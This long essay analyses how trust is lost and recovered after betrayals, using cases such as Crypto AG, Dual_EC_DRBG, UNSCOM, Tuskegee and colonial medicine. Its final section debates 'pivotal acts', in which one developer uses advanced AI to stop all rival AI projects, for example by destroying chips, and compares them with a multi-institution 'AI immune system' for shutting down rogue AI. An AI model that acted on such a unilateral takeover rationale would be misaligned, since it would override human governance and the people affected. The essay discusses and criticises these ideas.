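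In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. Buehler did not know that the machines he sold were rigged. Crypto paid $1 million for his release, using money the BND secretly supplied, and he came home wondering what the Iranians knew about his employer. He told his story to the Swiss press, and in 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported on the company's links to the NSA. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran, however, resumed buying almost immediately.

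Miller attributes some of this loyalty to bureaucratic inertia, especially in poorer countries, where governments never got round to replacing the machines. Other customers probably reassured one another unintentionally. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, told Miller he had dismissed the allegations as rumours because so many governments still had contracts, and he assumed they had tested the machines. The Soviet Union and China had been suspicious all along and never became customers.

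Crypto's business still shrank, and by the mid-1990s it would have gone bankrupt without American money. The publicity may not have been the main cause, because the firm also faced competition from encryption software. The BND sold its stake to the CIA for $17 million in 1993 because it feared exposure, and the CIA kept ownership until 2018.

Proof of the ownership came out in February 2020, but we can't learn much about customers' reactions from what happened next. The Swiss government had already suspended the general export licences of Crypto's successor companies, and it then held back decisions on individual sales. Linde's firm, Crypto International, announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 staff. Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise* reports the firm's claim that foreign governments, including some in the EU, were still placing orders when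 the ban stopped it from delivering them. The firm had an interest in blaming the government, but if the claim is true, some buyers reacted less severely than the Swiss authorities did.

A Swiss parliamentary committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the committee's findings, shows that Swiss intelligence knew about the company's foreign ownership from 1993. The intelligence service later used the weaknesses in the company's machines to read other countries' messages, with American consent, and did not inform successive defence ministers.

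Switzerland's general reputation seems to have survived this. It ranked seventh of 50 countries in a 2020 index of public image, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland's image abroad in 2020* (2020). But the index measures the opinions of ordinary people, so it provides little evidence of whether a defence ministry would still choose a supplier because it was Swiss.

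The committee also found that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. But another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, which the government discovered only in the 2000s. The committee still advised against buying encryption from foreign suppliers, because it thought the authorities could inspect devices this way only if the company designed and built them in Switzerland.

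### A random-number generator with a hidden key

A weakness in a published standard can spread to products from many companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US government agency, publishes cryptographic standards that companies around the world use. In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

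The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add points together and multiply them by whole numbers. If s is the generator's secret state, and x(...) means the first coordinate of a point, then

output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

next state = x(sP)

The standard supplied P and Q without explaining where they came from. Suppose that whoever chose them kept a number d for which P = dQ. They could take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and so find the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

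d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which reveals the next state and every number the generator will produce after that. Anyone who doesn't have d would have to calculate it from P and Q, which is far beyond existing computers.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 without accusing anyone, and NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 The New York Times, using Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into the standard. Nobody has publicly produced d, so there is no mathematical proof, but few cryptographers now doubt that the NSA did it.

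NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard, and its own staff may well have been deceived, but it still had to explain why it had not acted on the 2007 warning. It quickly advised people to stop using the generator, reopened the standard for public comment and later removed the generator from it. Outside experts whom NIST asked to review its work reported in 2014 that it had relied too much on the NSA's expertise. They recommended that it hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016 NIST published new rules for developing standards, including how it would work with the NSA.

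The NSA had more trouble regaining trust. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other friendly countries were resisting two new NSA ciphers at the International Organization for Standardization, partly because of what had happened with Dual_EC_DRBG. The organisation rejected the ciphers the next year. The experts had found no hidden weakness in them, but they no longer accepted the NSA's assurances.

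NIST ran an open competition for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. Researchers from many countries submitted designs and spent years attacking one another's. NIST published the first resulting standards in 2024, and companies around the world have started using them. This suggests that NIST regained much of its standing, or at least found a way to work that requires less trust in it. It may need that standing for AI too, because in 2023 the US government chose it to house the new AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed.

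### Inspectors in Iraq

Weapons inspectors can't work as openly as NIST, which could let anyone check its new standards, because a state that knows what inspectors are looking for can hide it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had little intelligence capacity of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries, and the United States lent it a spy plane.

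Iraq lied to the inspectors and moved evidence from place to place. So from 1996 UNSCOM, with help from American and other intelligence services, listened to the radio messages of the Iraqi units hiding it. These units also protected Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, so their messages were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. American officials replied that they had only been helping the inspectors do their job. The Post published a more damaging story in March. Barton Gellman reported that American agents, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' monitoring cameras and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications.

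The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. Some of the targets were buildings that belonged to Saddam's security services. Nobody outside the American government can say how far information from UNSCOM helped to choose them. But Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and it now had evidence. It had also spent those years hiding weapons programmes, so the spying can't explain why it first obstructed inspections.

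On the Security Council, Russia, China and France were already impatient with UNSCOM's inspections, and the disclosures made the commission much harder to defend against these three members. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but refused to give them any in return.

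Despite these rules, Saddam refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. He gave way in November 2002, only when the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors then carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The American government wasn't convinced that Iraq had none, and invaded in March 2003. Its own investigators later reached much the same conclusion as Blix's inspectors.

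### What this means for AI inspectors

UNSCOM is a better warning for an international agency to inspect AI than the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors are the model that proponents usually have in mind. An inspector in a large data centre could learn how it is guarded, which customers use it and perhaps how to steal the weights of its models. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would have good reason to want this information. An inspectorate would also struggle to do without experts from those two countries, since most people who understand the most advanced systems work there.

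An agency could sensibly start with UNMOVIC's rules, employing its own staff and taking intelligence from states without giving any back. But Gellman reported on equipment that UNSCOM's own leaders knew nothing about, and rules for honest staff would not have exposed it. The inspected country would need to examine every device before it entered a data centre, and ideally to keep an identical one to take apart. A device that stays on the site could send out only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the computers are training a model above a certain size.

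Such limits would make inspections less effective. UNSCOM started listening to Iraqi radio because Iraq was cheating, and an agency that only visits declared data centres will miss an undeclared one. It would probably still need states to tell it where to look. If the United States supplied the tip, China would have to judge whether the suspicion was real or the inspectors were spying for the CIA, and UNSCOM's history would make spying easier to believe.

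A fair inspectorate must also convince the countries that asked for the inspection. UNMOVIC reported accurately but could not stop a war, because the strongest member of the Security Council did not trust its findings. Either of the two leading AI powers could similarly distrust the findings of an AI inspectorate.

### Why customers stay

The acceptance threshold, (L + u) / (G + L), helps explain why so few of the American cloud firms' customers left. Refusing is worth u, which for an existing customer is the value of the best alternative minus the cost of switching to it. If the gain G from an American cloud service is 10, the possible loss L is 40, the best alternative is worth 6 and switching costs 8, then u is −2 and the threshold is 0.76.

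| Customer | u | L | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a first supplier | 6 | 40 | 92% |
| Already using the service | −2 | 40 | 76% |
| Choosing a first supplier, and encrypting its data | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| Already using the service, and encrypting its data | −2 | 10 | 40% |

With these invented numbers, a scandal that lowers trust from 95% to 80% would put off a new customer but not an existing one. A new customer that encrypts its data would still sign up, but only just. The survey that Out-Law reports partly fits this, since 62% of the companies not yet using the cloud said the leaks had kept them out. But that answer committed them to nothing, and some may have had no plans to use the cloud anyway.

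Switching costs can't be the whole explanation. Most of Europe's cloud spending in 2024 was new since 2017, and many of the buyers could have chosen a European supplier from the start. Most chose American ones, so they can't have thought the European ones were nearly as good. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, calls the gap an "impossible hill to climb" for European companies, since American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. Gartner (2026) expects sovereign cloud spending to move 20% of current workloads to local providers, but forecasters in 2013 also expected customers to leave American providers.

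An alternative also has to be safer than the supplier it replaces. Castro pointed out that German intelligence could monitor communications without a court order, so a German cloud offered less protection than its sellers implied. The risk was greater for governments that left Crypto AG. According to Miller, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, so a government could have switched from one CIA front to another.

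It should also matter whether customers see the firm as a victim of the spying or a partner in it, although there is much less evidence for this. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, an American security company, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in some of its software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products, but several speakers withdrew from its next conference. Google came across better when news broke that the NSA had tapped its cables, and it could show customers that it had responded by encrypting them. Encrypting cables was no answer to PRISM, because Google still had to obey lawful orders for data it could read.

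The sincerity of a firm's staff is also poor evidence that its products are safe. Buehler trusted his machines and spent nine months in an Iranian prison because of them. An AI company's staff might likewise be sincere but mistaken when they deny that their government can use the model to spy on customers.

Customers who distrusted American clouds after 2013 could at least encrypt their files, keep the keys and go on using the service. This works much less well for AI, because a model normally needs the unencrypted text of a document to work on it. A health ministry that wants an American model to check its hospital software must give the model the code.

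## Why lost trust lasts and when it returns

Vaccination began to recover within about two years in the Pakistani districts where the CIA's ruse did the most harm. In Iran, the students who seized the American embassy in 1979 were still reacting to a coup 26 years earlier. The cases differ in many ways, but in both, people had to decide how much a year without a scandal should reassure them.

### Betrayals and quiet years

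An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an outsider thinks a holder is either restrained or an opportunist, and is 80% confident that it is restrained. Even restrained holders betray outsiders in 2% of years, while opportunists do so in 40%. By Bayes' rule, each year changes the outsider's odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of that year's events if restrained) / (chance if an opportunist)

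Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the outsider learns of a betrayal, the odds become 4 × 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.2, and confidence falls to about 17%. A year without a betrayal multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63. After six such years confidence is back to 79%, and after seven it is above 80%.

This assumes that every betrayal comes to light. If only a quarter do, the outsider will hear of a betrayal in 0.5% of years if the holder is restrained and in 10% if it is an opportunist. The first scandal does as much damage as before, because the ratio is still 1 to 20. But a quiet year now multiplies the odds that the holder is restrained by only 0.995 / 0.90, about 1.11, because even an opportunist would have no known betrayals in nine years out of ten, so getting back to 80% takes 30 years.

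| Years since the scandal | Every betrayal comes out | A quarter come out | One in ten comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 96% | 35% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99% | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | over 99% | 80% | 39% |

A state or firm that keeps secrets well has more trouble regaining trust once one of them gets out, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it. Years without a scandal are also weak evidence when secrets take decades to come out. Proof of who owned Crypto AG took 50 years to emerge, so a foreign ministry that had heard nothing bad about the company by 1985 had learned very little about whether to trust it. A state or firm that has just been through a scandal may also hide its next betrayal more carefully, which makes the quiet years that follow even weaker evidence that it has changed.

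An inspector who uncovered every betrayal could cut the recovery from 30 years to seven, if outsiders believed the inspector. The example also assumes that outsiders keep watching and give the holder credit for each year without a known betrayal, though real people often do neither.

### Why good news counts for less

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In a study reported in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), 103 college students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news stories about a local nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. Only one story raised trust substantially, and it described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

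Slovic saw distrust of this kind as a side effect of American participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes, rather than a result of public ignorance. The same asymmetry appeared in Britain, where Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people about genetically modified food and found that bad news affected trust more than good news did.

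Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the example above, the outsider makes no errors in reasoning, yet one betrayal cancels out six quiet years. A plant that passes an inspection has only done what people expect, but few honest managers would falsify safety records.

People also interpret news in light of what they already think. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), about nuclear power and the food supply, provide evidence that the effect of news on trust depends on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news is good or bad. People may therefore judge an institution with a good reputation less harshly after a first scandal. Once it has lost that reputation, they may discount its good news, and trust will take longer to recover than Bayes' rule implies.

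These studies measured how people said they would react to news. None followed anyone long enough to see whether the distrust lasted.

### Staying away

Distrust can also keep people from the experiences that would change their minds. A parent who avoids a clinic doesn't find out that it now treats patients well. The best-known case is Black Americans' distrust of doctors.

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, which followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed untreated. Most of the men were poor, and the researchers offered them physical examinations, hot meals and money for their burial. Most believed they were receiving some treatment. The researchers kept withholding treatment after effective drugs became available. The press exposed the study in 1972.

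Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, found that older Black men became more distrustful of medicine, saw doctors less and died earlier after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972. They used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing older Black men with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972, and at different distances from Tuskegee, because they expected people to react more strongly if they resembled the victims and lived near them. They estimate that the life expectancy of a 45-year-old Black man fell by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

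Before the news, Black men had been catching up in their use of medical care. The share of those aged 45 to 74 who had seen a medical professional in the past year rose from 54% to 64% over about four years in the 1960s. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that women reacted less because most had dealt with doctors when they had children, so they could weigh the news against their own experience. The researchers expected men who had served in the armed forces to react less for the same reason.

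Another study they cite also connects distrust with avoidance. Among 600 Black men recruited in barber shops, medical mistrust was associated with two to three times the odds of delaying routine check-ups and blood pressure tests. But men who put off check-ups for other reasons might have come to justify the delay by distrusting doctors.

Something similar seems to have happened in Central Africa after a much larger medical programme. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent teams to treat and prevent sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams forced millions of villagers to undergo examinations and injections. The drugs were of doubtful value, and some people went blind, developed gangrene or died. Unlike the Tuskegee study, the programme was not secret, and the governments were trying to control a real disease.

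In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used French military archives to count the years in which colonial medical teams visited each area of what are now Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. The average area was visited in 15 different years. Young children had received about half of nine recommended vaccinations on average, but the share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas with 15 years of visits than in areas with none. The same difference in visits was associated with a 5.4-point higher rate of refusing a free blood test for anaemia or HIV, which is large given that only 4.8% of the whole sample refused.

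In surveys from Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas said they could reach a clinic as easily as anyone else, but they were more likely to have had no contact with the health services and had gone longer without seeking treatment. They had roughly the same opportunity as others to learn that medicine had improved, but they took that opportunity less often.

### What parents pass on

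Hardly any parents of young children in Cameroon today can remember the French campaigns. Lowes and Montero found that people were more likely to refuse a blood test if the campaign teams had often visited their own ethnic group, which suggests that parents pass on their distrust. People were also more likely to refuse if the teams had often visited other ethnic groups living nearby, so they probably pick up distrust from their neighbours too.

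The most famous study of inherited distrust, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011), covers a much longer period. It combines records of the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades with a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. The main analysis, of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups, compares how many people slave traders took from each group, relative to its land area, with how much its members trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, own ethnic group and other groups.

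The slave trade could damage trust in relatives and neighbours, even though Europeans ran the ships, because raiders and merchants rewarded Africans for betraying each other. In the 1840s a German missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had been enslaved. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. People who trusted nobody were safer in these conditions, and they may have taught their children to distrust others too.

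Members of the groups that lost the most people to the slave trade were less trusting on all five questions. The effect was modest, with trust lower by roughly 0.10 to 0.16 of a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of slave exports. Leaving aside differences between countries, slave exports and the study's other measures together explain 5.4% of the variation in trust in neighbours. Slave exports account for between 16% and 27% of that, or only about 1% of the variation.

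Nunn and Wantchekon tested whether less trusting groups had sold more slaves in the first place. They used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many slaves traders took but should not otherwise have affected trust, and the results were similar. In Europe and Asia, by contrast, people who live near the sea are not significantly more or less trusting than people inland.

The slave trade damaged political institutions as well as beliefs, so some people distrust their local council because it really is worse. When Nunn and Wantchekon accounted for how trustworthy people thought their council was, the slave trade's effect on trust in it fell by slightly less than half. To separate inherited beliefs from damaged institutions, they also compared the history of people's ancestors with the history of the place where they live now. Ancestry mattered at least twice as much. One theory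 is that distrustful voters choose weak institutions, which then give their children good reason for distrust.

Inherited attitudes can also fade. Nunn and Wantchekon cite research which found that, after 45 years of separation, East Germans favored government intervention more than West Germans did. The researchers estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. If a shock takes about as long to fade as it lasted, distrust from four centuries of slave trading should still persist, while distrust from one exposed operation should fade much sooner.

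### Doubts about the long-run studies

Neighbouring ethnic groups often share a climate, trade routes and history. If slave exports and trust both vary gradually across a map, they can seem related even if neither affects the other. In that case, 185 groups provide much less evidence than 185 independent cases would. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) raises this problem for the literature on how the distant past shapes the present, and lists the slave trade's effect on trust as one of the questions that literature studies.

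Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three checks for such geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most well-known results were no longer statistically significant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) proposed another test, which replaces the historical cause with random numbers that vary gradually across the map. If the random numbers predict trust nearly as well as slave exports do, we shouldn't believe that slave exports explain it.

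These criticisms are serious, but a result about typical studies doesn't settle whether any particular study is wrong. Nunn and Wantchekon did allow for similarities between nearby groups, using a method that Timothy Conley himself devised in 1999, and their margins of error hardly changed. Kelly's checks suggest that such precautions are often too weak.

Lowes and Montero's study also depends on geography but has stronger checks against other explanations. A general regional difference should also have affected other kinds of trust, but they found no effect on trust in neighbours, the police or local government. World Bank health projects did worse where the French teams had visited most, but projects in other fields did not. The size of the effect is less certain. When they predicted visits from how well the soil suited cassava, a crop that brought people into contact with tsetse flies,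 the estimated fall in vaccinations was 12.5 points, more than double the first estimate.

A critic challenged the Tuskegee result more directly in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, an article in Econ Journal Watch. After re-examining the data, the critic concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that there was no credible evidence that Tuskegee raised Black men's mortality. The critic still considered it plausible that the Tuskegee study created distrust. Other researchers can ask for the code, but confidentiality rules prevent them from simply downloading all the data. The 1.5-year figure is best treated as disputed until someone else has checked it.

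Of the three studies, the one on Central Africa provides the best evidence that distrust can outlive the people who were betrayed. It also suggests that distrust can stay within one field for decades, so people who refuse injections may trust the police as much as anyone else does.

### Germany, Japan and the uses of memory

Trust has also returned after far worse things than Tuskegee. In 1945 much of the world had reason to hate Germany and Japan. In a 2013 BBC World Service poll of people in 25 countries, Germany had the best ratings of the major countries listed.

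West Germany did much to make a repetition less likely. It paid reparations to Israel, joined a European body that supervised its coal and steel industries, and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Allied troops stayed there. Even so, when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, worried about what a reunited Germany might do. The treaty that allowed reunification limited the size of the German army. Other governments had come to trust West Germany, but they had also restricted it for more than 40 years.

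Views of Japan vary much more. In 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 78% of Filipinos had a favourable opinion of Japan, compared with 22% of South Koreans and 4% of Chinese. Japan had treated all three countries brutally, and about 100,000 civilians died in the battle for Manila in 1945. The severity of Japan's crimes therefore can't explain the difference on its own.

Politics seems to explain part of why distrust lasts. In 1972 China gave up its claim to war reparations when it restored relations with Japan. But from the early 1990s the Communist Party, looking for a new source of support after the Tiananmen Square protests, gave Japanese atrocities much more prominence in schools and museums. Some Japanese politicians helped to keep attention on the subject by visiting a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the country's war dead. Iran's government uses the 1953 coup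 in a similar way to the Chinese Communist Party's use of Japanese atrocities.

When Pew asked its question, China and Japan were also in a bitter dispute over islands, and the Philippines had its own dispute with China, which made Japan a useful partner. It is hard to tell how much of China's hostility toward Japan came from schooling and how much from the island dispute. But politicians can use an old grievance more easily when they can link it to a new one.

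### New leaders and old institutions

Some of the fastest recoveries in trust on record followed American elections. According to Pew, the share of Germans with confidence in the American president rose from 14% in 2008, under George W. Bush, to 93% in 2009, under Barack Obama. The share with a favourable opinion of the United States rose less, from 31% to 64%. In Turkey and Pakistan, favourable opinions stayed below 20%.

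The same thing happened in 2021. In 12 countries that Pew surveyed in both years, the median share with confidence in the president rose from 17% for Donald Trump in 2020 to 75% for Joe Biden. The median share with a favourable opinion of the United States rose from 34% to 62%. Both times, confidence in the president rose about twice as much as favourable opinion of the country. Most people in the 2021 survey called the United States at least a somewhat reliable partner, but few called it very reliable. They had just seen a president abandon his predecessor's commitments, and nothing prevented the next president from doing the same.

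The updating example can be extended to cover a change of leader. Suppose the outsider's confidence has fallen to 17%, and there is an even chance that the old leader, rather than the institution, was responsible for the betrayal. If it was the leader, the new one starts with a clean record and deserves 80% confidence. If it was the institution, nothing has changed. Overall confidence is then

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 17% ≈ 48%

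which is a big improvement overnight, but still well below the 80% that the outsider originally had.

The distinction between leaders and institutions also matters more the longer an outsider expects to depend on a holder. A health ministry that builds its hospital systems around an American AI model may depend on it under several presidents. Even if each president independently has an 80% chance of acting with restraint, the chance that three in a row will do so is only 51%. The ministry needs some reason to think the country's laws or courts would restrain a bad president, which a popular new president doesn't provide.

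The same reasoning applies to companies. A firm that replaces its chief executive after a scandal may quickly regain some goodwill, but customers still have reason to ask why nobody stopped the previous one.

### Reform after exposure

Institutions can respond to exposure by changing their rules. In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and revealed assassination plots abroad and illegal spying on Americans. Both houses of Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies, and a 1978 law required a special court to approve spying within the United States.

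Public trust didn't return quickly. In surveys that Pew compiled, about a third of Americans in 1976 trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and about a quarter did in 1980. Trust rose above 40% in the mid-1980s, when the economy was recovering. Vietnam, Watergate and inflation had all affected trust by then, so these figures don't show whether the reforms worked. Trust might have fallen further without the reforms.

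The reforms also gave foreigners very little protection. The new court mainly protected people inside the United States, and it worked in secret. In 2013, Snowden's documents showed that it had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so even the people it protected had reason to doubt it.

The response to Tuskegee changed everyday practice much more. In 1974 Congress required independent boards to review government-funded research on human subjects. *Integrating an antiracism curriculum into public health core courses* notes that the study's exposure also led to the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out ethical principles for such research. Review boards now check studies in advance and can reject them, so it would be very difficult to run the Tuskegee study in an American university today.

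Yet in 1996 a committee on the study's legacy wrote that it "continues to cast a long shadow" over Black Americans' relationship with medicine. The government did not apologise until the following year, when President Clinton did so. The reforms made researchers more trustworthy, but most patients never meet a review board or hear about a study that it rejected. People whose distrust keeps them away from hospitals are especially unlikely to learn about the improvement.

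### The cases that nobody studies

Scholars have studied Tuskegee and the slave trade because they had reason to suspect lasting damage. Hardly anyone studies a scandal that people forgot within a year. Kelly mentions a related complaint that research on the distant past offers answers in search of questions. With enough historical events and modern surveys to choose from, some pairs will correlate by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than the ones that don't.

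The bias could be large. Suppose 10 out of 100 betrayals do lasting damage, and researchers study eight of these but only two of the other 90. Lasting damage would then appear in 80% of the cases they study, although the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented too, because calculating the real ones would require a list of all exposed betrayals, which nobody has.

American researchers also deliberately infected prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala with syphilis and other diseases in the 1940s. The experiments became public only in 2010. They were arguably worse than Tuskegee, but scholars have studied their effects on trust far less. Scholars also discuss the coup in Iran much more than the CIA's secret funding of French and Italian political parties, which did no obvious harm to relations.

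Cases of recovered trust are also subject to selection bias. Germany and Japan are the standard examples partly because their recoveries were so remarkable. Both countries first lost a war, lived under occupation and adopted new constitutions. An AI firm that betrays its foreign customers is unlikely to go through anything comparable.

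## Whether one firm or state could act alone with decisive AI and keep the world's trust

The United States was far stronger than the Iranians or the cloud customers, but both could still respond to what it did. Iranians could seize the US embassy 26 years after the coup, and cloud customers could encrypt their files after the Snowden disclosures. Some people who work on AI risk have discussed a case in which nobody could respond. In this case, which they call a pivotal act, a single developer uses a very advanced system to stop every other dangerous AI project in the world.

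### The argument for stopping everyone else

The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Its proponents believe that an AGI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. Even if one developer builds a safe AGI, the next may be careless. If any careless project could be catastrophic, someone may have to stop them all, and the developer with the first safe AGI may be the only one able to do so.

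Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022. He thought the world might last only three months to two years once too many developers had AGI. His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the chips that developers use for AI. He admits this is frightening but argues that no mild alternative exists, because a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else.

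*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post, defends a strict meaning of "pivotal act" against people who stretch the term to cover anything helpful. Delaying other projects by five years would not count on its own, because the danger would return in the sixth. The actor would need either a way to end the danger within five years or the means to keep everyone stopped for as long as necessary.

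### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, replied in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first careful developer should therefore stop the others by force. His main reason is that the plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out.

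He imagines an organisation that spends years preparing to shut down its competitors. It has to hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, hostility towards the rest of the world. Some of them later leave for other companies, and outsiders learn of the plan through them and other channels. Other institutions no longer want to work with the organisation.

Trust also breaks down among the staff. As the organisation grows, its members know one another less well and may suspect that a new colleague with different opinions is ready to betray the plan. Critch later added that a chief executive would also have reason to fear these employees, because people willing to violate a competitor's boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer.

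Competitors see a contest that only one side can win. They fear losing their say over the future and their chance to try their own ideas about safety, and they may also fear for their physical safety. Critch expects this to make them take more risks to build AGI first. If the organisation builds it before them, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. All of this can happen even if the organisation never carries out the act.

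Critch offers no data for these predictions, and the historical record supports some more than others. Most of America's covert attempts at regime change became public, and Europe and China built their own navigation satellites because they did not want to depend on America's. But the owners of Crypto AG kept their secret for decades, so a small group might hide a plan longer than he expects. These cases provide little evidence about whether an AI company's staff would turn on one another.

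Giving up the plan might not remove all the distrust either. Critch wrote that the leading developers, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to favour pivotal acts. But a company with an overwhelming lead could still change its mind, and competitors that cannot tell what it intends may judge it by what it could do.

### Whether extinction outweighs distrust

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied that deciding for everyone else may seem odd, but that this matters very little compared with the death of every human. He is right if the only choices are a pivotal act and extinction. But Critch objects that planning the act makes extinction more likely.

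A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without any plan is d. Planning a pivotal act adds an earlier risk r, from racing and fear. If the world survives that, the act succeeds with probability s and removes the remaining danger. Planning it improves the odds of survival when

(1 − r)(1 − d + ds) > 1 − d

The table uses an invented 30% chance that the act succeeds.

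| Danger without a plan (d) | Survival without a plan | Survival with the plan, before counting r | Largest r at which the plan helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 37% | 73% |

Someone who puts the danger at 90% can accept a great deal of racing and fear, but someone who puts it at 10% should reject the plan if it adds even a 4% risk. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who argued with Bensinger in the discussion that followed, described much the same disagreement, saying that people who are nearly sure of disaster favour dramatic gambles more than people who are slightly more hopeful. Bensinger rejected the comparison with gambling because he sees a pivotal act as more like the particular key that opens a particular lock.

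People also disagree about how dangerous it would be to let other AGI projects continue. One reader of Critch's post asked why the first safe AGI could not protect people while those projects went on, for example by helping them respond to new diseases or by deterring attacks. Bensinger expected that, as computing power becomes more available and training more efficient, people will eventually be able to train an AGI that could destroy the world on an ordinary home computer. Another commenter answered that governments and large companies would stay well ahead of individuals, so they could contain a dangerous system after someone built it. If Bensinger is right about home computers, containment would have to work against millions of people rather than a few companies.

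### A pivotal process

Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions instead. He calls the result a pivotal outcome and the route to it a pivotal process. In June 2022 he gave the example of an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with equipment that could shut down computers apparently running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install part of it. He thinks this would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and that fewer people would fear a single group was about to take over.

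He thinks humanity should develop the ability to shut down AI in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build it themselves. In his account, a developer's job is to show surprising new AI capabilities to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them, so that those outsiders help regulate the technology.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was too vague to assess. He asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He argued that Critch's version sounded less frightening than his own only because it left out these details. The criticism is fair. A country that doesn't want foreigners to switch off its computers may object just as much if twenty governments can do it as if one company can, though it would have more governments to appeal to.

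Bensinger worried that each added institution could slow down the most careful developer while careless ones carried on. He also distinguished making one product or developer safer from making the world safer. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A ban on pivotal acts could likewise make each careful developer less dangerous but leave the world in more danger.

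Bensinger thought most of humanity's hope lay in a planned pivotal act. Kulveit disagreed, and put the chance that one would be the solution at about 2–5%. He argued that safety usually comes from many layers of protection. Engineers mainly rely on such layers to make a nuclear power station safe, he said, even though heroic firefighters might occasionally save one. Bensinger answered that AGI is too new for us to learn much about it from other complex systems.

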